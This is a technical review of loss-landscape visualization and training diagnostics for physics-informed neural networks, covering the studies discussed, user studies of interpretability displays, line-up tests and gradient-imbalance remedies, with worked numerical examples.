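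They recorded the training of a real network, ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, after randomly projecting its parameters into 30,000 dimensions. Each principal component's share of the variance was similar to that in a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, especially towards the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift produces the same pattern. The network kept moving in a consistent direction, but the rest of its movement looked much like noise.

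Random walks give a baseline for the training paths of PINNs. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard plotted training paths for the one-dimensional equation y″ + f = 0, whose solution is zero at both ends, and for a rubber-like disc that a force twists while its edge stays fixed. They trained with two losses, the squared residual of a standard PINN and the energy of the system, which is lowest at the solution. Training on the energy is known as the Deep Ritz method.

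| Training path | First component | Second component | Second component's share of what the first leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional equation, energy | 78.7% | 16.4% | 77% |
| One-dimensional equation, residual | 79.7% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Twisted disc, energy | 91.8% | 4.7% | 57% |
| Twisted disc, residual | 90.0% | 6.2% | 62% |
| Random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 39% |

All four paths are more concentrated than a random walk. Drift alone does not explain this, because a strong steady drift would enlarge the first component but leave the last column at about 38%. The claim that these paths are low-dimensional therefore still holds, though the fair baseline for their 92% to 97% is 76%, not zero. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard also note that the higher components oscillate more, but that would happen in a random walk too.

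Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that needs no projection of the path. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trained the same networks but let the parameters move only along a few random directions. The 480-parameter network on the one-dimensional equation reached its usual loss with 10 directions, and the 775-parameter network on the disc did so with 50.

Many of these plots colour the background by the loss. This can mislead, because the program computes the colours for networks that lie exactly in the plotted plane, while the real networks lie slightly off it. The colour beneath a point on the path is therefore not the network's loss at that step. If the loss surface has a curvature of 5,000 in a direction off the plane, an offset of 0.05 in that direction can add 6.25 to the loss.

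### Rugged and smooth landscapes in PINNs

Much of the work on why PINNs fail uses one equation, convection, in which a wave travels at a speed s without changing shape:

∂y/∂t + s ∂y/∂x = 0.

If the wave starts as h(x) and moves at speed s, the solution is h(x − st). Although this is easy to write down, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that PINNs fail on it when the wave is fast. They linked the failures to a loss landscape that became more complicated and so harder to optimise. Training the network on gradually harder versions of the problem reduced both the error and its variation over ten random starts, and the slices of the loss landscape around the result were much smoother.

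The loss for the final speed is the same function of the parameters however training begins, so gradual training does not smooth its landscape. If both slices use that loss, they show two regions of a single surface, and the ordinary run ended in the rugged one.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, in contrast, plotted slices of the loss surface in nine random planes for each of their problems and losses. They saw some saddles near the starting parameters, with more for the disc. Near the solution, the surface was smooth and bowl-shaped in every plane.

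A model with two adjustable numbers shows how the two findings can both be right. Let the wave start as sin x, and let the "network" be y = a sin(x − ct), with a height a and a speed c to learn. Averaged over a wavelength, the squared error in the starting shape is ½(1 − a)² and the squared residual is ½a²(s − c)². The loss is their sum:

L = ½(1 − a)² + ½a²(s − c)².

The solution is a = 1 and c = s. The Hessian there is the identity matrix for every s, so the surface around the solution is a round bowl for both slow and fast waves.

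If training starts at a = 1 and c = 0, with a true speed of 50, the residual term is 1,250, and the quickest way to reduce it is to flatten the wave. The height falls to 1/2,501, and the loss settles near 0.4998. There the loss surface is a trench with walls of curvature 2,501 and an almost level floor, where the slope in c is only 0.000008. Gradient descent would need about 1.6 million units of time (step size multiplied by number of steps) to bring c within 0.01 of the true speed. The steep walls allow only small steps, so this would take about two billion updates.

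With a true speed of 1, the same model needs about six units of time. Raising the speed from 0 to 50 in steps of 1 therefore takes about 300 units of time, which is consistent with the success of gradual training. If the starting shape is built into the model, a is fixed at 1 and the loss is ½(s − c)², a parabola for every speed.

Real networks can fail in many other ways, but this model matches the main differences between the studies. The convection PINNs had to learn the starting and boundary values through penalties, and reducing these can conflict with reducing the residual. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard multiplied their network's output by a factor that vanishes at the boundary, so their loss needed no such penalties, which they suggest may explain its simple shape. Their bowl-shaped loss surfaces were also centred on successful solutions. In one of their tests on the disc, with randomly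 scaled starting weights, 4 of 20 runs never reached the low loss of the others, even though the surface around the solution was smooth.

Some of their conclusions come from slices and others from the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the two kinds of evidence disagree on one point.

| Claim about the surface near the solution | Nine random slices | Eigenvalues of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| It curves upward | Bowls in every plane | The negative curvature shrinks to about zero during training |
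| It is smooth | No ripples within a distance of 1 | Not informative, because they describe only the centre |
| It is well-conditioned, meaning about equally steep in all directions | Fairly even bowls | Contradicted, because a few eigenvalues are large and most are near zero |

The eigenvalues support the first claim much better than the slices. On conditioning, the slices look as random slices through a very uneven surface would be expected to look, as in the example with 10 steep directions and 990 level ones. During training, the largest eigenvalue grew while most stayed near zero. For the disc, differentiating the squared residual at every stage took too much computation, so its eigenvalues come from a smaller network and only from the start and end of training.

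Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trace part of the loss's flatness to redundancy in their network's last layer, which adds up 20 learned functions. Only 11 of these were independent under the energy loss and 13 under the residual loss, so certain changes to the weights leave the solution untouched, however large they are. They took 500 steps along the flattest directions and ended about 20 units from a solution whose parameter vector had a length of about 8, yet the loss changed by less than a billionth. Two points far apart in a plot of training can therefore represent nearly the same function.

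Another of their experiments changed the picture without changing the network. When they evaluated the loss at 100 new random positions for each grid point, the slices of the energy loss turned into noise, while the slices of the residual loss became rougher but kept their bowl shape. At the solution the residual is zero everywhere, so the choice of positions doesn't matter. The energy still varies from place to place, so its average over 100 random positions changes with each draw. A rugged slice may reflect how the loss was computed rather than how hard the network is to train.

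Two studies returned to the convection equation and measured slices by their topology, meaning how many separate dips they contain and how these connect. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) found that the surface became more complicated as the wave got faster, and the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues was consistent with this. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) used three- and four-dimensional slices built from the Hessian. At higher speeds, where the error was larger, it found a surface that was more bowl-like but had more saddle points. A bowl-like surface therefore does not guarantee a good solution, even in slices built from the Hessian.

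Speed also changes the scale of the loss. The residual contains the term s ∂y/∂x, so a small change in the network's slope affects the squared residual up to 2,500 times as much at a speed of 50 as at a speed of 1. Dividing the equation by s would remove that factor without changing the solutions. Some of the extra sharpness at high speeds therefore comes from how the equation is written.

### Exploring slices interactively

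The simplest interactive approach is to vary the weights themselves. FuNNscope, a 2022 tool by Doknic and Möller, draws slices parallel to the axes of the parameter space, according to Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LossLens*. Such a slice is easy to interpret because each of its directions is a single weight, but it can still miss a saddle. Consider the loss

½(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) − 0.6(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃).

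The loss curves upward along each weight and in the plane of any two weights. But if all three weights change by the same amount w, the loss falls by 0.3w².

Xie and colleagues' tool LossLens shows many trained networks at once. Its main view is a graph in which each node is one network. Networks with similar internal features sit close together, and rings around each node show its performance and its ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Lines between the nodes show whether a path of low loss connects two networks. A straight slice can make two solutions look separate even when such a path connects them. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions of their one-dimensional equation, but also a curved route with no barrier.

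For each pair of networks, LossLens searches for a low-loss curve between them, finds the point where the loss differs most from the average loss of the two ends, and subtracts the loss at that point from the average. If the ends have losses of 0.02 and 0.04 and the curve peaks at 0.53, the score is 0.03 − 0.53 = −0.50, which indicates a barrier. A score near zero means that the networks are well connected. A positive score means that the curve passes through better networks than those at its ends, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a sign that training failed. Yet they also draw thicker and straighter lines for larger scores, so pairs with positive scores would appear to be the best connected.

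Clicking on a node opens a slice of the loss landscape along two random directions, with a merge tree beside it. The tree shows how pools would form and join if water rose over the slice. Each dip starts a new pool, drawn as a branch, and two pools join when the water reaches the saddle between them, drawn as a fork. A companion plot, the persistence diagram, shows how far the water rises before each pool joins another. Both are computed from the two-dimensional slice, so they show the dips in the slice and not the minima of the full landscape. A dip in the slice may well be on a slope in one of the missing directions.

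Xie and colleagues tested the tool on the convection equation, using 100 networks for a wave speed of 1 and 100 for a speed of 50. The fast-wave networks were more spread out in the graph than the slow-wave ones, had more poor connections and made larger errors. Xie and colleagues then compared the local views of one well-connected network and one poorly connected network. The slow-wave slice was flat, while the fast-wave slice had a rough persistence diagram, many more branches and no clear minimum. They concluded that a higher wave speed makes the landscape sharp locally and poorly connected globally.

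This conclusion is plausible, and it agrees with Krishnapriyan and colleagues, whose finding prompted the test. But the comparison is between two equations with losses on different scales, and the local part uses only two of the 200 networks. A better test would check whether, among the 100 fast-wave networks, those with smaller errors also have smoother slices and better connections. If not, the display would only reflect the wave's speed, which the user already knows. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison. They do report that four networks led to similar conclusions as 100, which is useful because the graph's measurements for the PINNs took about two hours on a supercomputer node with four graphics processors.

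Another of their case studies shows that slices and eigenvalues can give conflicting indications of sharpness. They trained some image classifiers on ordinary images and others on images with added corruptions. From the ordinary group they selected the network with the smallest Hessian eigenvalues, and from the corrupted group the sharpest network, which had one large eigenvalue. The merge tree of the second network had fewer branches, which they took as confirmation that it lay in the flatter minimum. A tree drawn from a random slice cannot confirm that, because one steep direction among many barely affects the average curvature that the slice shows. In a third case study, on the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, the text and the figure caption are inconsistent about which network has more branches.

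Five researchers from outside the project tried LossLens in a 90-minute session. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated it 4.3 on average for helping them understand a model's loss landscape, 3.4 for helping them infer the model's implicit properties, and 3.1 for how easy the designs were to understand. They explored the developers' own case studies after seeing them demonstrated, so the ratings reflect their impressions and do not show whether they could have identified a failing network on their own.

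## Studies of the people who use the displays

No one outside the project read the plots in Coelho and colleagues' case studies. To find out what other people get from a display, a researcher can ask them how well they understand the model, or ask them a question about it that has a right answer. The results can differ, because people can feel sure they understand a model and still answer wrongly. For example, someone might study an arrow plot of the predator–prey system for five minutes and say that it is now clear. If the researcher then covers the plot and asks what happens next from 50 prey and 5 predators, the same person might answer that the prey fall. The equations give dN/dt = 5 − 5 = 0 and dP/dt = −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the prey hold steady for a moment while the predators increase.

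A display could make users feel they understand a network better while making their answers about it worse. For example, NeuroViz's animation staggers the weight updates. A student who thought training worked that way might rate the tool as very clear and still be wrong about the order of events.

### How students rated NeuroViz

Sharma and Rawassizadeh recruited 31 graduate students in computer science and data science from advanced machine learning courses. All of them had studied neural networks, and 61% had already used a tool for visualizing them. They worked remotely and spent five to seven minutes on each of seven tools: NeuroViz, TensorFlow Playground, Netron (which draws the layers and connections of a saved network) and four teaching tools for particular kinds of network. The students explored the tools without set tasks and then filled in a questionnaire, in which 30 of them also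 ranked five of the tools from 1 (best) to 5.

| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) | Mean rank for clarity | Mean rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 1.68 | 4.20 | 2.47 | 2.23 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 1.75 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 | 2.11 | 3.85 | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 | 2.15 | 3.89 | Not ranked | Not ranked |
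| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.27 | 3.94 | 2.47 | 2.70 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.19 | 3.82 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 2.38 | 3.63 | 4.00 | 3.87 |

The usability score comes from ten standard questions about how easy a product is to use. Sharma and Rawassizadeh call 80.97 "excellent", a band that starts at 80.3. With 31 people and a standard deviation of 12.99, the margin of error is almost five points either way, so the tool's true score could fall below that band. None of their tests found a significant difference between NeuroViz and Playground. NeuroViz had a slightly better average rank for usefulness, 2.23 against 2.30, which is a total difference of two places across 30 students, and Playground ranked ahead of it on clarity.

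The statistical tests comparing NeuroViz with other tools are stricter than they need to be. To allow for six comparisons, one can multiply each p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the tools were equal) by six, or lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0083. Sharma and Rawassizadeh did both, so they report better usability than only four of the tools and no significant difference in workload from any. With a single correction, NeuroViz has significantly better usability and a significantly lower workload than every tool except Playground. Netron is the only tool it significantly outscores on trust, with one correction or both.

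The study's design is also somewhat unclear. Sharma and Rawassizadeh describe a single session with all seven tools in random order, but they attribute the two missing ranks to evaluating LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer in a separate phase. Students in a later phase may have judged the tools against different expectations.

The claim that over 70% of participants saw more transparency comes from an open question about all the tools together. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 (73%, or 61% of all participants) said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks. Three reported no change because they already knew the material, and the other four gave mixed answers. Some of the 19 may have had Playground or CNN Explainer in mind.

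The study did not test understanding. Sharma and Rawassizadeh chose free exploration to see how well each tool supports intuition, and they list learning outcomes as future work. A test would not have taken long, because NeuroViz prints the weights and activations. A researcher could pause it before an update, point to a connection into the output, and ask which way its weight will move. If the output is too high and the unit feeding it is positive, the weight goes down. Comparing the answers with those of students who saw the same numbers without the pulses would show what the animation adds.

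### Confidence and the faults people found

Other researchers have measured both confidence and performance. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, so the whole model can be plotted. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

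Kaur and colleagues had built six problems into the exercise. Two were questions about the model's limits, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and most participants answered them well. The other four were faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, Kaur and colleagues had overwritten the age with 38, the average, so the plot of income against age had a spike at 38. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, yet only four of the 11 participants noticed the spike. Three noticed that two columns both recorded education, three noticed the arbitrary bins for working hours, and one noticed a job category that appeared under three names. In total, the participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

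One participant wrote of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The plot correctly showed that the model predicted a higher income at that age, but the participant took this as a fact about people. A user of a neural ODE makes the same mistake by reading a stable rhythm in the arrows as a property of the animals. The data scientists could check the plot against their everyday knowledge of age and income, but a scientist who trains a network to discover an unknown law has less prior knowledge to check against.

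Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled plots, in which the names of the inputs were swapped so that the least important ones appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, few people mentioned any suspicion, and only 18.3% rated the model as unready for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the scrambled plots.

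People who saw the additive model's curves answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than people who saw SHAP's, and found the work less demanding. The underlying models were not identical, so the type of plot may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result gives some reason to prefer plots like the one-variable curves that Laber and colleagues drew for their networks, since each curve is a direct graph of part of the model.

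### Predicting what a unit responds to

Some studies ask people to find a planted fault, and others ask them to predict what the model will do after a change. The most careful prediction experiments concern feature visualization in image classifiers. This method starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase the activation of one unit, much as training adjusts weights to reduce a loss. The result often looks like an eye, a texture or part of an animal, and the method's advocates hold that it isolates what causes the unit to respond.

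In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that people who know what causes a response should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed in one copy where it reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and were asked to choose the copy that would activate it more. The 323 crowd workers each saw only one type of reference image. Two of the researchers also took part as experts on the task.

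| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, presumably by judging which patch hid something important. A rule that ignores the unit and always chooses the copy whose main object is still visible scored 63%. People who saw feature visualizations scored 67%, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. The gain varied by unit. A few units were easy to predict, but for most of them people scored at or slightly above chance.

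Zimmermann and colleagues found that people were right 67% of the time after seeing feature visualizations. Without the control group, which saw no reference images, this would have looked like a modest success for the method.

Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a larger test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were natural. Feature visualizations helped less than natural images in every network where the researchers compared the two. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but was no easier to interpret.

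The 80% accuracy came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped steeply with natural references and fell close to chance with feature visualizations. Participants had learned something about a unit's strongest responses but could say little about how it behaved otherwise.

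### What carries over to scientific models

The percentages probably don't apply to a predator–prey network, because its input has only two numbers and a heatmap can show a unit's output over the whole state space. An image has thousands of pixel values, so nobody can draw a unit's response to all possible images.

The weakness of pictures of extremes does transfer, as a small example shows. Suppose the populations can reach 50 prey and 12 predators, and the network contains the units tanh(0.1N − 0.1P − 1) and tanh(0.1N − 0.5P − 4). Both are most active at 50 prey and no predators, so a feature visualization would show the same state for each. At the equilibrium (30, 5), however, the first returns 0.91 and the second almost −1. The picture shows which corner of the plane activates each unit most, but not where the unit's output changes sign, which matters more for the shape of the field.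 The heatmap would solve the problem here, but not for a model with 16 state variables, like the drone of Izzo and colleagues. Researchers have also deliberately built networks whose feature visualizations mislead.

The design of the experiments transfers best. A researcher could show one group the arrow plot of a neural ODE and another group only its time plot, then ask both groups which of two new starting states will lead to the higher peak in predators. Their answers could be scored once against solutions of the learned equations and again against solutions of the true equations or measurements of the real system. The difference between the scores would show how often people confuse the model with the real system. A simple rule, such as always choosing the state with more prey, should serve as a baseline.

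A test for users who want to improve a model could instead ask them how to correct an error. If a PINN has a large error in one corner of its solution, participants could choose between two remedies, such as extra training points in that corner and the heavier physics weight that Xing and colleagues' collaborator suggested. The researcher could then train both versions to see which has the lower error. This would measure whether the display helps people correct a network, but each question would require two training runs.

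Two groups that built scientific tools, Xing and colleagues and the makers of LossLens, asked outside researchers for their opinions. Neither reports a test in which users had to predict what a network would do or choose a fix that the researchers then tried.

### False findings while exploring

People also browse dashboards without a question in mind until something strikes them. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often such findings are real. They generated the data, so they knew which patterns existed, then asked participants to explore it with a visualization tool and report what they found. Over 60% of the reported insights were false.

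Garg and Wang (2022) describe the experiment's procedure in their lecture slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*. One dataset was about sleep and had 10 attributes, such as hours of sleep and stress level, and another was about shopping and had 12. Participants wrote down their findings, for instance that people over 55 sleep less on average, and each reported between five and six. Zgraggen and colleagues also used video, audio and eye tracking to identify comparisons that participants made but did not report, and found about 22 more per person.

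The unreported comparisons matter because each one is another chance to mistake noise for a pattern. If someone makes 28 comparisons in data that contain no patterns, and each has a 5% chance of looking convincing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The share of false findings also depends on how many real relationships the data contain. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and only five pairs in the sleep data were truly related, so someone who named related pairs at random would be wrong 89% of the time. The observed 60% error rate was lower, so the plots carried some information, but not enough to rely on.

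Zgraggen and colleagues tested the reported findings at the 5% level on the same data, and 11% of those that passed were false, because people had chosen them for looking good in that dataset. Testing on new data lowered the figure to 4.6%. Correcting for all the comparisons, including the unreported ones, lowered it to 6% without new data. The slides also report that a background in statistics made no significant difference to accuracy, at least among novices.

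Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that the participants had no reason to be careful and that the tool did not show uncertainty. They contrast the result with an earlier study by Battle and Heer, in which people answered specific questions about a dataset and got at most a quarter of them wrong.

In their own experiment, Sarma and colleagues rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time. Each graph showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in a region, and participants had to choose the regions where the average store made a profit. Those who saw the individual stores as dots did worse than a statistical test that does not correct for the number of graphs. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than that test, but not as well as a standard method for limiting false findings. Showing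 uncertainty helped, and the incentives may also have helped, but people still accepted too many chance patterns.

An arrow plot from one trained network does not show how much the arrows might have differed. A user who looks through six slices of a chemical reaction at five stages of training sees 30 pictures, and one of them is likely to contain something odd. The user can check the oddity against trajectories that the network never saw. The spread of arrows across several networks that start from different random weights is comparable to a confidence interval. That spread can be too small, because networks of one design may share a bias. For example, Göring and colleagues' untrained recurrent networks all had a single resting state.

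### The line-up test

Sarma and colleagues mention another safeguard, graphical inference, in which people compare a plot with plots of data generated under a null hypothesis, a model without the pattern of interest. In the line-up test, a formal version of this procedure, a researcher hides the real plot among 19 plots generated from the null model and asks someone who has never seen it to pick the one that looks different. If the real data also came from the null model, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20 = 0.05.

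With five viewers, the probability that at least three pick the real plot by luck is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

This calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently. Viewers who all see the same real plot will not be fully independent, because they may all notice the same chance feature. If they always agreed, the probability would be 0.05 again, however many viewers there were. Giving each viewer a fresh set of null plots reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

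More viewers make the test more sensitive. If the real plot stands out enough for half of all viewers to find it, five viewers have a 50% chance of making at least three correct picks, and ten have about a 95% chance. Ten viewers who were guessing would make at least three correct picks with probability 0.012, still assuming independence.

To see how this might work for a learned vector field, take a neural ODE trained on a recording that goes round the unit circle, with scatter of about 0.05 in the points. Its plot has arrows converging on the circle, and the user wants to claim that the rhythm recovers from disturbances. The null model is the neutral field (−y, x), in which a disturbed rhythm stays disturbed. The procedure would be:

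1. Generate 19 recordings from the neutral field, with the same measurement times as the real one and random measurement errors of the same size.
2. Train a network on each, with the same design, solver and settings as the original, and a different random start.
3. Draw all 20 fields on the same grid with the same arrow scale, and shuffle them.
4. Ask people who have not seen the original plot which panel has the arrows that converge most strongly on the circle.

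If some of the scatter comes from disturbances the real system recovered from, the original field should converge more strongly than the rest. If the real recording stays exactly on the circle apart from measurement error, the 20 networks receive equivalent data, and viewers will pick the original about one time in 20, as they should when the data cannot show whether the system recovers. If all 20 panels show converging arrows, the convergence comes from the network's design and training, which a user could not have known from the original plot alone.

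Viewers need no knowledge of the system, and training 20 small networks takes little computation. Choosing the null model is harder. Shuffling the order of the measurements requires no equations, but it destroys the smooth motion along with the convergence, so viewers would find the original at once even if the true field were neutral. Their success would show only that the data came from an orderly system, which was not in doubt. To check that viewers can recognize convergence, the researcher can also run a line-up in which the hidden plot comes from a network trained on a simulated system that does converge. If viewers can't find that plot, their failure to find the original is only weak evidence against convergence.

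## Experiments that change the network to test a picture

A line-up test can show that a pattern in a plot is unlikely to be a fluke, but not whether the pattern affects the network's predictions. Suppose a dashboard shows that the boundary term of a PINN's loss has tiny parameter gradients, and that the solution is wrong near the boundary. This doesn't establish that the tiny gradients caused the error. The gradient of a squared error e² with respect to a weight w is 2e · ∂e/∂w, so it is small either when the error is small or when the weight has little effect on it. For example, an error of 0.001 with a sensitivity of 1 gives a gradient of 0.002, and so does an error of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 0.002. A histogram of gradients therefore can't distinguish this good fit from this bad one.

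An error map would settle that point, but it would not show whether the small boundary gradients cause the errors. A rapidly oscillating solution might make those gradients small and also be hard for the network to represent. Small gradients and large errors would then occur together across many equations, even though enlarging the gradients would not reduce the errors.

To test this directly, the researcher enlarges the boundary gradients, keeps the equation, network and starting weights the same, and measures the error again. Because the change may have unintended effects, the experiment also needs a control, a comparable change that should not help if the claim is right.

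### Unequal gradients in PINNs

Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, went from a plot to an intervention. They trained a PINN on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, with the known solution sin(πx) sin(4πy) on a square. After 40,000 updates, the network fitted the boundary poorly, and its relative error was 18.1% according to one figure and 15.7% according to the text. They then plotted separate histograms of the boundary and residual gradients for every layer. The boundary gradients clustered sharply around zero, and the residual gradients were far larger.

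The proposed explanation was that a differential equation without boundary conditions can have infinitely many solutions. A network with large residual gradients and small boundary gradients quickly learns one of them, but usually the wrong one.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this happens. Let the equation be u″ = −C² sin(Cx) on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends and C = 4π. The true solution is sin(Cx). Let the "network" be u = a sin(Cx) + b. The offset b disappears when the program differentiates, so the residual is zero for every b as long as a = 1. The averaged squared losses are

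L_residual = ½C⁴(a − 1)²

L_boundary = b².

The curvature is C⁴ = 24,937 in a and only 2 in b. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2/24,937. With half that step size, a reaches 1 in one update, but b takes about 57,000 updates to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Multiplying the boundary loss by 12,468 makes the curvatures equal, and b then also converges in one update.

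Wang, Teng and Perdikaris set the weight automatically during training. Every ten updates, their program divided the largest residual gradient by the average size of the boundary gradients and moved the weight towards the result. They also tested a new architecture that multiplies the inputs together inside the network. The table gives the range over nine network sizes, each averaged over ten random starts.

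| Model | Relative error | Improvement over the standard PINN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PINN | 8.1–31% | |
| Automatic weight | 0.45–5.4% | 4.5 to 27 times |
| New architecture | 0.94–5.3% | 4 to 11 times |
| Both | 0.15–1.1% | 23 to 97 times |

The improvement of 50 to 100 times claimed in the abstract holds for the combined model at most network sizes, but not all. The result for the automatic weight is strong evidence that the imbalance mattered. The error fell at every network size, and in the original example it fell markedly along the boundary, where, according to the explanation, the fault lay. On a second equation, Klein–Gordon, the weight cut the error from 17.9% to 1.06% without lengthening training.

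Still, the new architecture also cut the error several times over without any reweighting, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The comparison lacks a run with a fixed boundary weight, such as the factor of 10 that Tahimi used, so it shows that a heavier boundary term helps, but not that the weight has to follow the gradients.

### A theory of the imbalance

The rule for the weight came from looking at histograms. In a later paper, Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, acknowledged that it worked in practice but had no theoretical justification, and they derived another rule from the neural tangent kernel. For a PINN, this kernel K measures how much an adjustment that corrects the network at one boundary or interior point changes its boundary value or residual at another. If training takes very small steps, the errors at all these points change according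 to

d(errors)/dt = −K · (errors).

If K stays constant, the errors split into independent components, each of which shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue of K. The average eigenvalue for the boundary points therefore measures how fast the network learns the boundary conditions, and the average for the interior points measures how fast it learns the equation. In their test on the one-dimensional Poisson equation, which has the same form as the example above, the interior eigenvalues were much larger.

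The new rule weights the two losses so that their average rates match. In the two-number model, the average rate is C⁴/2 for the interior points and 1 for the boundary points, which gives a relative weight of 12,468. The earlier rule gives C⁴|a − 1|/|b|, which depends on the current errors. If both errors are 0.1, the weight is twice what it should be. If a is within 0.001 of its target while b is off by 0.1, the weight is 249, which is fifty times too small. The earlier rule has the same ambiguity as the histograms because a gradient combines the size of an error with the network's sensitivity to its weights. The kernel contains only the sensitivity.

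The theory applies to fewer problems than the remedy does. Wang and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training for the Poisson equation and a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. They saw much the same in simulations with three hidden layers, and conjectured that it would hold for nonlinear equations too. *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports instead that for nonlinear equations the kernel is random at the start and changes during training, even in the limit of infinite width. The formula for the errors still applies at each moment, but a reader could not predict the rest of training from a dashboard that plotted the kernel only at the start.

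### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Gradients can also conflict in direction. *PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In one, the gradients point in roughly the same direction but differ greatly in size. In the other, they are similar in size but oppose each other. The usual measure of agreement in direction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

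Histograms of the residual and boundary gradients can't show the angle between them. Suppose a network has two weights, the residual gradient is (10, 0), and the boundary gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. Swapping the boundary gradient's two entries would leave its histogram unchanged but change the cosine to +0.6.

The table follows the conflicting pair through one small update of size η. The program moves the weights against the direction shown.

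| Update | Direction | Change in residual loss | Change in boundary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | (9.2, 0.6) | −92η | +7η |
| Boundary loss weighted by 10 | (2, 6) | −20η | −2η |
| Weighted by 10, then passed to Adam | (1, 1) | −10η | +0.2η |

Weighting makes the two gradients equally long, so both losses fall, but slowly, because the angle between the gradients is unchanged. When two gradients have equal length, each loss falls at (1 + cosine) times the rate it would have from its own gradient alone. That is 20% here and would be 2% at a cosine of −0.98. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) describes a further problem, shown in the last row. The optimizer transforms the direction before it changes the weights, and a direction that lowered every loss may no longer do so. Adam's first update has the same size for every weight, which turns (2, 6) into (1, 1), and the boundary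 loss rises again. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris used Adam, so their gradients went through the same transformation.

In *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025) call conflicts between gradient directions a "critical bottleneck". They introduce an alignment score that extends the cosine to more than two gradients, and report that optimizers which use curvature reduce the conflicts and consistently outperform Adam. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026) plotted the score as a diagnostic. In one of its models, which satisfies the boundary conditions by construction, alignment fell during training. The paper attributes this to the easy improvements coming first, after which the remaining loss terms compete. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) gives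 a geometrical reason for conflict between the residual and the boundary. The parameter settings with a low residual form a curved valley, so a step that improves the boundary fit generally climbs the valley's side and raises the residual. In the two-number model, the valley is the straight line a = 1, so b can change without raising the residual, and only the sizes of the gradients matter.

In *Challenges in Training PINNs*, Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) instead trace the difficulty to conditioning. The derivatives in the residual make the loss surface far steeper in some directions than in others, as with C⁴ and 2 in the example. They found that Adam followed by L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients, did better than either method alone. A new method that uses curvature more directly improved the results further.

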